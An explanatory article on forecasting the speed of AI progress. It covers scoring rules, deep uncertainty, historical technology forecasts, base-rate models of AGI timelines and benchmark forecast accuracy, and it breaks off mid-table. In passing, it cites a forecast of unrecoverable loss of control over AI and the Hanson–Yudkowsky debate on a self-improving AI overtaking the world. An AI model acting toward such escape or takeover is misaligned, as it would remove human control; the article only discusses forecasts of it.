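# Can the speed of AI progress be predicted? Forecasting under deep uncertainty

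## What does it mean to predict the speed of AI progress?

AI forecasting means estimating how soon artificial intelligence systems will reach a given level of ability, how quickly people will adopt them, and what will change as a result. Machine-learning researchers, economists, professional forecasters and amateurs on prediction platforms all do it, using methods such as surveys, betting markets and trend extrapolation. Legislators, investors and students choosing a degree act on these forecasts, which can differ by decades. They differ partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because people answer different questions, or questions too vague to have an answer.

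In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, published a forecast that is about as precisely specified as forecasts get. It predicts a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates time horizons on software tasks, and the longest it had reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the longest that METR would have reported by 11:59 pm Pacific time on December 31, 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

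Almost any future would fit the prediction "AI will transform work", because it has no date and doesn't specify whose work will change or by how much. Many public claims are more specific than this but still open to interpretation. For example, the AI company Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tries to restate that prediction so that events could prove it true or false. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as people across most mental work.) The author defines the predicted AI before giving a probability of around 6%. That probability applies to the author's definition, so someone at Anthropic could accept the reasoning and still reply that the company had meant something else.

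### Capability, adoption and impact

A forecast of AI progress can be about capability, adoption or impact, and a claim such as "AI will transform work" combines all three. Even a precise forecast can mislead readers who mistake which one it is about. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is the spread of a technology into regular use by people and firms. Impact is the change AI causes in output, employment or daily life after people adopt it.

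*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, makes nearly the same distinctions. It separates three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is integrated into widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

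Capability, adoption and impact also require different evidence. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to compare AI systems, provide evidence of capability. FrontierMath, for example, contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model with no customers can score well on it. AI companies' revenue is a rough gauge of adoption. Impact is the hardest to observe because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI, and nobody can observe the latter.

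Forecasters can predict one measure of AI progress well and another badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score, a measure of capability, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the survey's closest measure of adoption, was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Cotra, who took part, noticed that her own errors were the opposite of what conventional wisdom predicts, which is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate real-world usefulness.

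A forecaster can also predict a benchmark score correctly but misjudge what it implies about AI capability, because the tasks in the benchmark may differ from real work. Epoch AI points out that the machine-learning problems in one widely used test are "clean", with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

### From a number to a verdict

A point forecast is a single value, such as 24 hours. It doesn't show whether 20 or 60 hours would surprise the forecaster. An interval shows how uncertain the forecaster is. Cotra's interval of 15 to 40 hours runs from her 20th to her 80th percentile, so if she judges her uncertainty well, about 60% of such intervals should contain the true value. A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen. For example, the public forecasting platform Metaculus asked *Will an AI achieve >85%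 performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* The answer turned out to be no.

Forecasters can also spread probability over every possible result. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* covers the hardest part of that benchmark at the end of 2026. In May, traders gave a 30% chance to a score between 60% and 70%, 27% to the next band up, and 4% to a score of 90% or more.

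Forecasts of dates often combine the probability that an event happens at all with the year it is expected if it does, and readers tend to overlook the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey that defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system exists. *If* that happens, the median year was 2050. Someone who holds exactly those two views gives AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and reaches even odds only some years later, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" is a misleading summary.

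Resolving a forecasting question means deciding what actually happened, and good questions specify in advance how to do this. Manifold's rules cover which AI systems count and what happens if the benchmark's makers release a new version. The Forecasting Research Institute lets a majority of its own panel decide, which is less precise but hard to avoid with a concept like AGI. Friends who know the field will use their best judgment to resolve some of Cotra's predictions, such as that AI will probably be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests.

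Even a carefully worded question can become hard or impossible to resolve. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion, and then OpenAI dropped the category. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, with a deadline of September 2026, gives values for three benchmarks but marks FrontierMath Tier 4 "annulled". Cotra anticipated a similar problem. METR would need new tasks to measure a 24-hour horizon, and new tasks would change what the number means. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That is close to Cotra's median, but it was measured on different tasks from the earlier horizons.

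### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, they may have judged badly, or this may be the one time in five when an 80% forecast is expected to miss. Telling the two apart requires many forecasts.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of ten events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about seven happen. Cotra gave five of her looser predictions about an 80% chance each and wrote that she therefore expected to get four right.

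Calibration alone is a weak test, though. Suppose that 50 of 100 events occur. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. A second forecaster gives half of the events a 90% chance, and 45 of them occur. She gives the other half a 10% chance, and 5 of them occur. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful. A scoring rule has to reward both calibration and the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

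Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, supplied the best-known rule. Meteorologists had argued for over half a century about how to verify forecasts, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, named agreement on a "scale of goodness" as one of the main difficulties. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1:

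B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example above, the forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 and the one who sorts the events scores 0.09.

The log score is the logarithm, here the natural logarithm, of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The table gives both scores for the three risk-rating questions from the 2025 survey that resolved, using the median probabilities reported by Epoch AI. Each question asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating in one area.

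| Would the rating rise? | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| Average | | | 0.26 | −0.72 |

Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 and −0.69, slightly better on both measures. Three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill, but the table does show that one miss, the 30% forecast, can outweigh two forecasts on the right side of 50%.

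Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.30 and reporting 50% gives 0.25, both worse.

The Brier and log scores penalise confident errors differently. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, little worse than the 0.81 for having said 10%. The log score doubles, from −2.3 at 10% to −4.6 at 1%. This matters for the most extreme AI forecasts, such as Cotra's 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by the end of 2026. A sceptic might have said 0.005%. If the event doesn't happen, the two forecasts score almost identically under either rule, so years without such a catastrophe would barely distinguish a sound estimate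 from one that is a hundred times too low.

A superforecaster is a generalist forecaster chosen for high accuracy, measured by scores like these, in past forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a place in the top 2% of a large US government-funded tournament as one of its criteria. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes a current index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50-50 scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on it, and an ordinary human forecast averages 62.8. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't would also score 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.10. Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so comparing people who answered different questions requires an adjustment that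 may itself be wrong.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Forecasters usually start estimating a probability from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Some people in the 2025 survey reasoned this way about a coding benchmark. Scores on earlier benchmarks had quickly approached the maximum once they began to climb, so they expected the same here. The median forecast was 88%, modestly above the actual result of 80.9%.

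For other questions, nobody can agree on which cases are comparable. The economist Frank Knight used this difference to separate risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know the chances, either from symmetry, as with a die, or from a long record of similar cases, as with fire insurance. Knight called a situation uncertain when it is too unlike others to be grouped with them, so there is no record from which to calculate the chances.

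Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Of the 90 balls in an urn, 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which makes sense if they think black has a chance below one third. Most also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think black has a chance above one third. No single probability for black fits both choices. People seem to be avoiding bets that depend on the unknown mix.

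Whether they are making a mistake has long been disputed. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage argued that every uncertainty can have a probability. They treated a probability as a degree of belief that shows in the bets a person would accept, and Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they had a probability for every event. A choice can imply a probability even if nobody states one. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, a government that cares only about expected losses and turns it down is acting as if the chance of that loss were under 2%. Defenders of this view regard the typical choices at Ellsberg's urn as errors.

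Their opponents think the rules of consistency are too demanding. Someone who knows only that between 0 and 60 of the balls are black can justify a range of probabilities for drawing a black one, from zero to two thirds, but choosing a single figure would imply knowledge they don't have. In 2003, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND brought this idea into decision research with the term deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel argue in *Deep Uncertainty* that probability cannot handle doubt about the model or disagreement among experts over the probabilities, and that these kinds of uncertainty are more important than those it can handle.

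Cotra's horizon forecast is a fair test of both positions. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that she suspected the trend had recently steepened, so she raised her median to 24. The first camp handles doubt about a model in the same way, by weighing the candidates and blending them. Seven weeks later, after seeing one new model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, she decided that 24 was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 by the end of the year. METR's November figure of 27 hours was far closer to her earlier estimate, although the tasks had changed. She could state a probability at every stage, and the January one held up respectably. But she raised her estimate fourfold because of a single data point, and an insurer's estimate of house fires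 would not change that much on so little evidence.

The claim that probabilities are impossible looks too strong for questions that resolve within a year or so, since people do produce them and the better forecasters reliably beat guesswork. But Sarma and colleagues observe that experts necessarily lack a track record in forecasting AGI, and that even experts who share an employer, similar training and the same evidence often disagree widely about when it will come. A panel can still report a median of 2050, but nobody will be able to score that forecast for a long time.

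## What does the history of technology say about the odds?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but people have been forecasting other technologies for well over a century, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. The history of technology offers two base rates that bear on AI. The share of technology forecasts that turned out to be right suggests how far to trust someone who predicts a date. We can also count how often new technologies have transformed an economy, which suggests how likely AI is to do so.

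### How often technology forecasts come true

Arguments about forecasting tend to begin with a famous mistake. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone hoping to draw power from the atom was talking moonshine. The remark annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. By the end of 1942 Enrico Fermi's team was running a reactor in Chicago.

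Simon's forecast was far too early and Rutherford's far too late, but two examples can't show how common either mistake is. People retell these forecasts because the forecasters were eminent and the errors spectacular, while a cautious forecast that was about right doesn't make a good story. Muehlhauser (2019) observes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that writers who think long-range forecasting works list forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it doesn't list failures. A fairer method is to take a set of forecasts recorded in advance and count how many were right.

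In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% counted as accurate. The most accurate forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, while the least accurate included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in other fields.

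Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, giving odds as high as five to one in favor, or 83%. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) infers that they considered each of the main 100 even more likely, which makes them hugely overconfident.

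*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Specialists predicted their own subjects no better than non-specialists did. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change, so assuming that little will change is not a safe default. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

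The evidence is less clear on how much accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) drew on about 300 forecasts. It counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38–39% of the time and longer ones only 14%, even though the longer ones were allowed more years of error. But *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by a member of the same team, checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, many of them about population, energy or the economy, and found no horizon more accurate than another.

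Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to name a date too early as too late, which counts against the view that technology forecasters are always too optimistic. However, a forecast's timing error can be measured only if the event eventually happens, so this finding leaves out forecasts of things that haven't happened, such as human hibernation.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, judged forecasts much more favorably. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. Overall accuracy was "quite high". This may be partly because they counted a technology as having arrived if a prototype had passed its tests, or if someone in any country had put it on sale or used it experimentally. That is a test of capability,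 which is easier to pass than the tests of adoption or impact that such studies often use.

All these counts depend on choices that graders made after the fact. Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to grade, and they turned claims such as "it is possible, if research goes well" into flat assertions that the technology would exist by 2020. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

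People can disagree about whether a forecast was right even when it gives an exact number. A 1972 forecast had atmospheric carbon dioxide reaching 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. A strict judge would call this a miss, but it would be a success under the 30% rule, which allows a 28-year forecast to be off by eight years.

A forecaster's hit rate also depends on how hard the forecasts were, since anyone can score well by predicting what is nearly certain. The 45% therefore reflects which forecasts Kahn and Wiener chose to make as well as how good they were at forecasting. Usually nobody recorded what a well-read person would have guessed at the time, and forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. As a rough starting point, it seems reasonable to give a confident, dated claim about a new technology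 somewhat less than even odds, and higher odds if the claim is about computing.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

AI is a branch of computing, the field where forecasters did best, but predicted dates for human-level AI have a poor record. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 included such a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year the forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts.

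The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Forecasters most often put AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. That range accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 that they attributed to non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The theory fit the data poorly, since only 12 of the 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate fell within five years of the expected death.

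The paper gives reasons to expect forecasts of AGI to be poor. Research on expert judgment finds that people become good at tasks they repeat with quick feedback, and nobody gets feedback on the date of AGI. The paper also distinguishes grind, meaning progress that needs only money and steady work, from insight. Managers can often predict when grind will be finished, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous conjecture will be proved. The paper's example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was proposed in 1859 and was still unproven more than 150 years later, when the paper was written. Many forecasters predicted that AI would arrive once computers matched the processing power of the brain. This prediction assumes that only grind remains, and the forecasters often gave no argument for that assumption.

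The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public dataset has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for each prediction's method, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgment. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

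Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who made them. AGI was 10 to 25 years away in 54% of predictions by people working specifically on it, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers, and 13% of those by everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group put AGI more than 75 years away. The groups differ, but the samples are small, and the difference doesn't show who is right.

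The preference for a date about twenty years away remains after the correction, but it may reflect who publishes predictions more than what researchers believe. AI Impacts argues that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The database counts that whole survey as one prediction, giving it the same weight as a single enthusiast's essay.

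It can be reasonable to keep saying "twenty years". If the chance of a breakthrough were the same every year, the expected wait would stay the same however long people had already waited. How much forecasters should revise their estimate of that chance after years without a breakthrough depends on how sure they were of it at the start, and there is a standard way to calculate the revision.

### What seventy years without success imply

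Anyone who wants a base rate for AGI, or for an economic transformation, must first decide what to compare it with. This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and counting more carefully within one class can't show whether it was the right class to use. The least ambitious choice is to compare the coming years of AI research with past years.

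Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to do this in the 18th century. His example was someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before any trials every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then (s + 1)/(n + 2).

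AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Under Laplace's rule of succession, seventy years without AGI give a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, of it arriving in the next year. The chance of still not having AGI after ten more years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives two reasons not to trust this figure. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so someone using it in 1956 would have been 91% confident of AGI within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting in two-year periods instead of single years lowers the 91% to 83%, and counting in months raises it to 99%.

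Davidson keeps Laplace's framework but chooses the starting point by looking at other technologies. Suppose that the first trial had a 1/N chance of success and that n trials have failed. Under Davidson's preferred assumption about how quickly to learn from failure, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2, which gives 10/81 as before. Davidson's central estimate is a 1/300 chance of success in the first year of AI research. After 70 failures, the chance is 1/370 for the next year and 10/379, or 2.6%, for the next ten years. The annual figure falls so little because someone who started at 1/300 would not have expected success by now. AI's long history of disappointment is therefore only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon, though AGI could still be far off.

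The 1/300 is a judgment based on several reference classes. Davidson lists 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. Davidson considers this class the least relevant, although it has the best data. If two developments in history have transformed work and society as AGI might, AGI's first-year chance should be below about 1/130.

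A year is an odd unit for measuring AI research, because the field is far larger now than it was in 1956. Davidson instead counts a trial each time the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI grows by 1%. If the total grows by 11% a year, each year contains between ten and eleven trials. Growth across US research has averaged 4.3%, or about four trials a year, and Davidson sets N so that a field growing at that rate would get the same answer as counting years would give. For a forecast made at the end of 2020 about the sixteen years to 2036, N is about 1,270, n about 670 and m about 168. The formula gives 8%, twice the figure from counting years.

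The probability rises again when trials are measured by computing power. Each trial is then a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system, which had been growing very fast. The table gives Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036. The first three columns of figures use different probabilities of success on the first trial, and the last uses the high value with a later starting date.

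| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible. For the bottom row, Davidson assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the lower figure was passed after about two years.

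One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's report, called the method useless, arguing that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials needn't be real, because they are a way to spread belief over how much effort AGI will take. A model with several steps to complete in sequence also gave similar answers after a few decades.

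A more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are. In 2021, Davidson thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. In late 2026, it more likely makes them too low, because public models can complete some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day.

### Which past technologies is AI like?

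People who expect AI to change the economy gradually often compare it with general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which spread into almost every industry over decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a well-known paper that makes this comparison. People who expect disappointment compare AI with overhyped technologies. One example is nuclear excavation, which the US government spent about two decades testing and no industry adopted.

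Both classes are defined by their outcomes, so neither can give the odds of success or failure. A technology counts as general-purpose only after it has spread everywhere, and as overhyped only after it has disappointed people. The share of overhyped technologies that disappointed is therefore 100% by definition. These comparisons can still suggest how long success takes or what failure looks like. To estimate the odds, a forecaster needs a class whose members somebody chose before the outcome was known. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list is one of the few. It includes both business computers and human hibernation, which each seemed very likely at the time. But the list can be used to measure whether innovations appeared, and most of those that did never transformed an economy.

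Very few developments have greatly sped up economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson argues that the world economy has passed through three modes of growth, doubling about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the shift to industry made it about 60 times faster again. Another shift of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson considers intelligent machines a likely cause.

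The most dramatic precedents form a class with only two members, the arrival of farming and of industry. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a model like Hanson's by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If Protestantism was a fluke and industry could not have developed without it, for instance, then industry did not have to arrive on schedule. They found that Hanson's model conflicts with many plausible views of this kind. By contrast, Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to need only a market economy and no major catastrophe.

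A larger sample exists for the narrower question of how often progress jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search by AI Impacts through 38 technological trends for events that clearly delivered more than a century's worth of progress, at the previous rate, in one go. The search found ten. The clearest example is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

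On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump, or about 1% per decade, but the jumps made up 14% of all progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that they or others suspected had jumps. The two AI trends in the sample, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

Some of the jumps had gradual causes. Aircraft improved steadily from 1903, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When they did in 1919, they were already around four times as fast as the best liners. Forecasters could have predicted this jump by plotting the speed and range of aircraft, but not from the record crossing times alone. AI could surprise people in the same way if it improves steadily at a job but isn't useful until it reaches a certain level of reliability.

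Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend can depend on which curve is used to describe the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But an accelerating curve fits the earlier data better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The base rate of such jumps can therefore depend on a modeling choice that few readers will notice.

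### The argument over the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped write a school textbook that his team expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague how similar teams had fared, and the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. Kahneman called reasoning from the team's own plans and recent progress the inside view, and comparing the team with similar ones the outside view. The outside view has a good record on projects like this, and many forecasters recommend starting with it.

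Whether the outside view works for AI was a central question in Hanson's 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks or less. Hanson thought this unlikely, partly because earlier accelerations had spread across whole economies without leaving one small group in control. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view suits cases that resemble past ones about as closely as those resemble each other. This is true of textbooks, but an AI that redesigned its own intelligence would be doing something no farm or factory had ever done. Yudkowsky thought the evolution of the human brain was a closer parallel, and that it suggested a far more abrupt change.

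Hanson answered that people can invent a causal story for almost any future, so they should rely on concepts that have already worked in other cases. That is a fair worry about Yudkowsky's argument. But Hanson's own reference class has only two members, and choosing it over the evolution of the brain required the kind of judgment about causes that the outside view is supposed to replace. Forecasters call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" because each side can always propose another class.

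Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2021 that people should stop using the phrase "outside view" because it had come to cover reference classes, extrapolated trends, deference to experts, and suspicion of anything that sounds strange. The shared name makes studies that support one of these seem to support the others, though they may not. The literature on AI timelines does use the term for different methods. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an outside view is the argument that AI must advance exponentially because other parts of computing have. Davidson applies the term to a method that assumes almost nothing about the path of AI progress. Kokotajlo recommends that people name the method they are using, so that others can ask how well it has worked.

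Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against treating a base rate as the final answer. Davidson's report instead offers its 8% as a starting point for people to adjust. Suppose someone thinks the abilities of today's AI systems are ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Starting from 8%, that person should end up at about 47%. Starting from the ends of Davidson's range, 1% and 18%, the same evidence leads to 9% and 69%. Two people can therefore agree on how to read the evidence about current AI and still disagree sharply about the odds because they began with different views of history.

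## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been since 2021?

To turn a starting figure such as Davidson's 8% into a forecast, people have to judge how fast AI is improving now. Since 2021, several groups have recorded such judgments as numbers with deadlines, many of which have passed. AI usually did better on tests than the median forecaster expected, sometimes far better. But one jump in ability can make many forecasts wrong at once, so a long list of errors may be weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it looks.

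### From 7% to 50% in a year

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had created, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Another benchmark tested whether AI could recognize actions in videos, and the last tested whether it could recognize images altered to fool it.

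The best score on MATH was 6.9% when a forecasting contest opened. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, found that they had given scores that high almost no chance. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they predicted, but resistance to altered images improved more slowly.

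The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model whose results Google released on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. Progress was still much faster than the forecasters thought likely. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had considered even that ambitious.

The forecasts missed partly because Hypermind's software limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, a forecaster in the contest who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record that used a tool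 without the limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance to a MATH score above 50% in 2026, four years later.

Forecasts for the next year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. Steinhardt (2023) judged in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, and the MMLU result was again far outside the range they expected.

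Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. In 2022 he suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the contestants, since at least one had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. A year later, experts who gave numerical forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy, did fairly well. He concluded that experts' casual remarks had been a poor guide to what they would predict when they tried to be accurate.

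Steinhardt's final ranking put Metaculus and himself first, then AI experts from a separate 2022 tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, then Hypermind. Sarma and colleagues cite this as the kind of evidence that should decide how much weight each type of forecaster gets on longer-range questions. But the evidence was thin, because it covered only two benchmarks. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus then expected for that year, before the real scores were known.

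### Superforecasters and domain experts

The tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what AI later achieved. QuALITY, in the table, tests understanding of long texts.

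| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
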